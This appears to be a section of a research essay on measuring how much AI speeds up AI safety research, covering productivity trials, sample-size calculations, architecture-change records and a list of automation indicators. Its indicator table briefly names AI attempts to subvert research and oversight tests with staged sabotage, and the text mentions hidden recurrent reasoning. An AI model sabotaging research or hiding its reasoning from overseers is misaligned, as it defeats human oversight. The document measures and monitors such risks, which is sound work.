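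- Tasks that are too easy. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Once the best models score near 100%, the curve can't show further progress.
- Faulty tasks. If a fifth of the tasks have wrong answers or impossible instructions, the curve levels off at 80% however capable the models are. People should recheck every task that all the models fail.

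Companies are best placed to run this test, since outsiders rarely have access to a family of frontier models in five sizes. Outsiders could run it on open models, but they would have to extrapolate further.

### A trial with safety researchers

A high score doesn't guarantee faster research, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

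That result describes the tools of early 2025, and repeating the trial proved difficult. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It found that AI cut task time by 18% for those who had taken part before and by 4% for newcomers, but both intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Some participants also ran agents in the background while doing other work, so it was unclear how long a task had taken.

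METR suggests fixed tasks, shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, and randomizing people rather than tasks. A trial for safety research could combine all four. Senior researchers would write a set of one-week projects, again divided equally among the four kinds of work, and choose questions they would have wanted answered even without AI. The trial would then randomly assign each researcher to do all of their projects either with AI or without it.

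Letting researchers pick their own projects could inflate the result. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but isn't important to the project. This is one reason METR expects reported speed to overstate value.

The main outcome would be the time from question to accepted result, with the same rules for checking and review as in the target. Becker and colleagues' method of analysis suits this well:

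log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 for people who may use it and 0 for the rest, and the speed-up is e^(−b). Each researcher forecasts how long a project would take without AI before learning their group, which lets the analysis allow for harder projects. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of S at the usual 5% significance level,

projects per group ≈ 15.7 × σ² / (ln S)²

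where σ is the spread of the error in log time. The interval that Becker and colleagues report implies that σ was about 0.62, so times typically varied by a factor of 1.9 either way after allowing for the forecast. Research projects are probably less predictable than programming tasks.

| Typical variation | To detect 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.9 (σ = 0.62) | 37 | 13 | 5 |
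| Factor of 2.7 (σ = 1) | 96 | 33 | 14 |
| Factor of 4.5 (σ = 1.5) | 215 | 74 | 30 |

These numbers assume that every project is independent. If each researcher does four projects and the correlation between them is 0.3 (an invented figure), the number of projects must rise by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. In the middle row, 33 projects become 63, so a trial that can detect a twofold speed-up needs about 16 researchers in each group. With 40-hour projects and pay of $150 an hour, the trial would cost around $580,000 in wages if AI halves the time.

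If this trial found a twofold speed-up, the 95% interval would be about 1.2 to 3.2. That would rule out a thirtyfold speed-up but wouldn't show whether AI has reached the threefold target. Four times as many researchers would halve the width of the interval on the log scale.

The projects must be ones that most people can finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with ordinary internet access completed the series (about four or five people in each group). At that rate, detecting even a doubling would take more than 300 people per group. The analysis must also include researchers who give up, and record their time as at least the time limit. In METR's second trial, one programmer finished none of the tasks he was assigned to do without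 AI, and leaving out such cases makes work without AI look faster than it is.

New models will probably arrive before the results do. A METR researcher who worked on the biology trial writes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles. But a result for an older model is still useful as a fixed point on the effective compute scale, and a second trial using a model with one OOM more effective compute would show how much the speed-up grows per OOM.

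### Testing the claim about architecture

Testing Cirstea's other claim, that a smaller gap brings fewer architectural changes, requires a record of what developers change and when. For each new generation of models, a developer could report how many network components it replaced, whether it changed the training method, and whether the model can feed hidden results back into itself without writing them down. It could also report how many OOMs of effective compute it gained since the previous generation. An auditor could publish the counts without revealing the designs.

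The most informative generations are those that take a long time but add few OOMs, or the reverse. Suppose one generation takes 12 months and adds 0.75 OOM, and the next takes 6 months and adds 1.5. The first should have about twice as many changes as the second if changes arrive at a steady rate over time, but about half as many if they are proportional to the OOMs added. A single pair is weak evidence because counts of, say, two and four could easily reverse by chance, so the record would have to cover many generations and several developers.

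Such a record could test the claim for components and training methods within a few years, but changes in the flow of computation are too rare to test it that quickly. If they happen once every eight years on average, an illustrative rate, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in four years, so their absence would barely count as evidence.

Tests of prototypes would give an earlier warning. If they show that the advantage of a looped or recurrent design is still growing at larger scale, developers will have more reason to switch to it, even in a short gap.

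Outsiders currently know neither half of the comparison. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, many frontier companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

### Indicators of automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators for tracking the automation of AI research. The right-hand column below is a judgement based on their descriptions of how to collect each one.

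| Indicator | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Outsiders, for released models |
| Trials comparing people, AI and both together | Outsiders, for released models |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Outsiders, for released models |
| Fall in the compute needed for a given score | Outsiders, roughly |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Outsiders, for numbers only |
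| Division of compute between uses | Outsiders, roughly, from spending |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Companies |
| Staff reports of AI use and productivity | Companies |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies |
| Defects in AI-made work | Companies |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies |
| Whether oversight catches staged sabotage | Companies |
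| Actions AI may take without approval | Companies |

For the gap in safety research, the most useful company data are probably staff surveys and time records, separated by team. If a safety team needs half as many human hours for comparable projects, that measures the speed-up almost directly. Surveys cost less than time records. METR recommends asking managers about the value of the work rather than researchers about their speed.

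Defects and oversight affect how much time people must spend on checking, although the indicators for them don't measure capability. If the rate of undetected defects rose, the thirtyfold target would be further away in practice, even if test scores improved.

Some of the other indicators are ambiguous. Compute's share of spending can rise because chips become more expensive, and companies may hire more researchers as AI makes each one more productive. Most of the indicators also lag behind events, and near full automation they can fail to show the most important changes. If AI works 50 times faster than people, raising its share of the work from 95% to 98.6% doubles the overall speed-up from about 15 times to 30 times, but the increase in share would look minor in a report on automation.

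Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form. The figures include how companies divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Economists need this breakdown to estimate the returns to research. Companies might understate automation to avoid regulation, so the figures would need independent checks.

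### How to update the gap

The table below applies to a thirtyfold speed-up across all four kinds of safety research. "Leave" means the observation should barely change the central estimate, though it may change the date or the range.

| Observation | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trial finds a threefold speed-up in all four kinds of work | Narrow | Conceptual work has been the slowest |
| A trial finds the same speed-up in evaluations and red teaming only | Leave | The slowest work still limits the field |
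| AI designs evaluations that experts choose to use | Narrow | This tests judgement directly |
| A developer really tries, and its team is less than three times as fast | Widen | Lack of effort no longer explains the result |
| Held-back models score as the curve predicted | Leave | The range becomes narrower |
| Scores level off below the target on sound tasks | Widen | Current methods may never reach it |
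| Models do much worse on new tasks than on old ones | Widen | Leaks probably inflated earlier scores |
| METR's time horizon doubles on schedule | Leave | The estimate already assumes this |
| AI writes 95% of a company's code | Leave | Coding is only part of research |
| Staff report more speed but no more value | Leave | They may be doing less important tasks |
| Growth in compute slows | Leave | The date moves, but the requirement doesn't |
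| A leading model adopts hidden recurrent reasoning | Leave, then remeasure | An OOM may be worth more or less with the new design |
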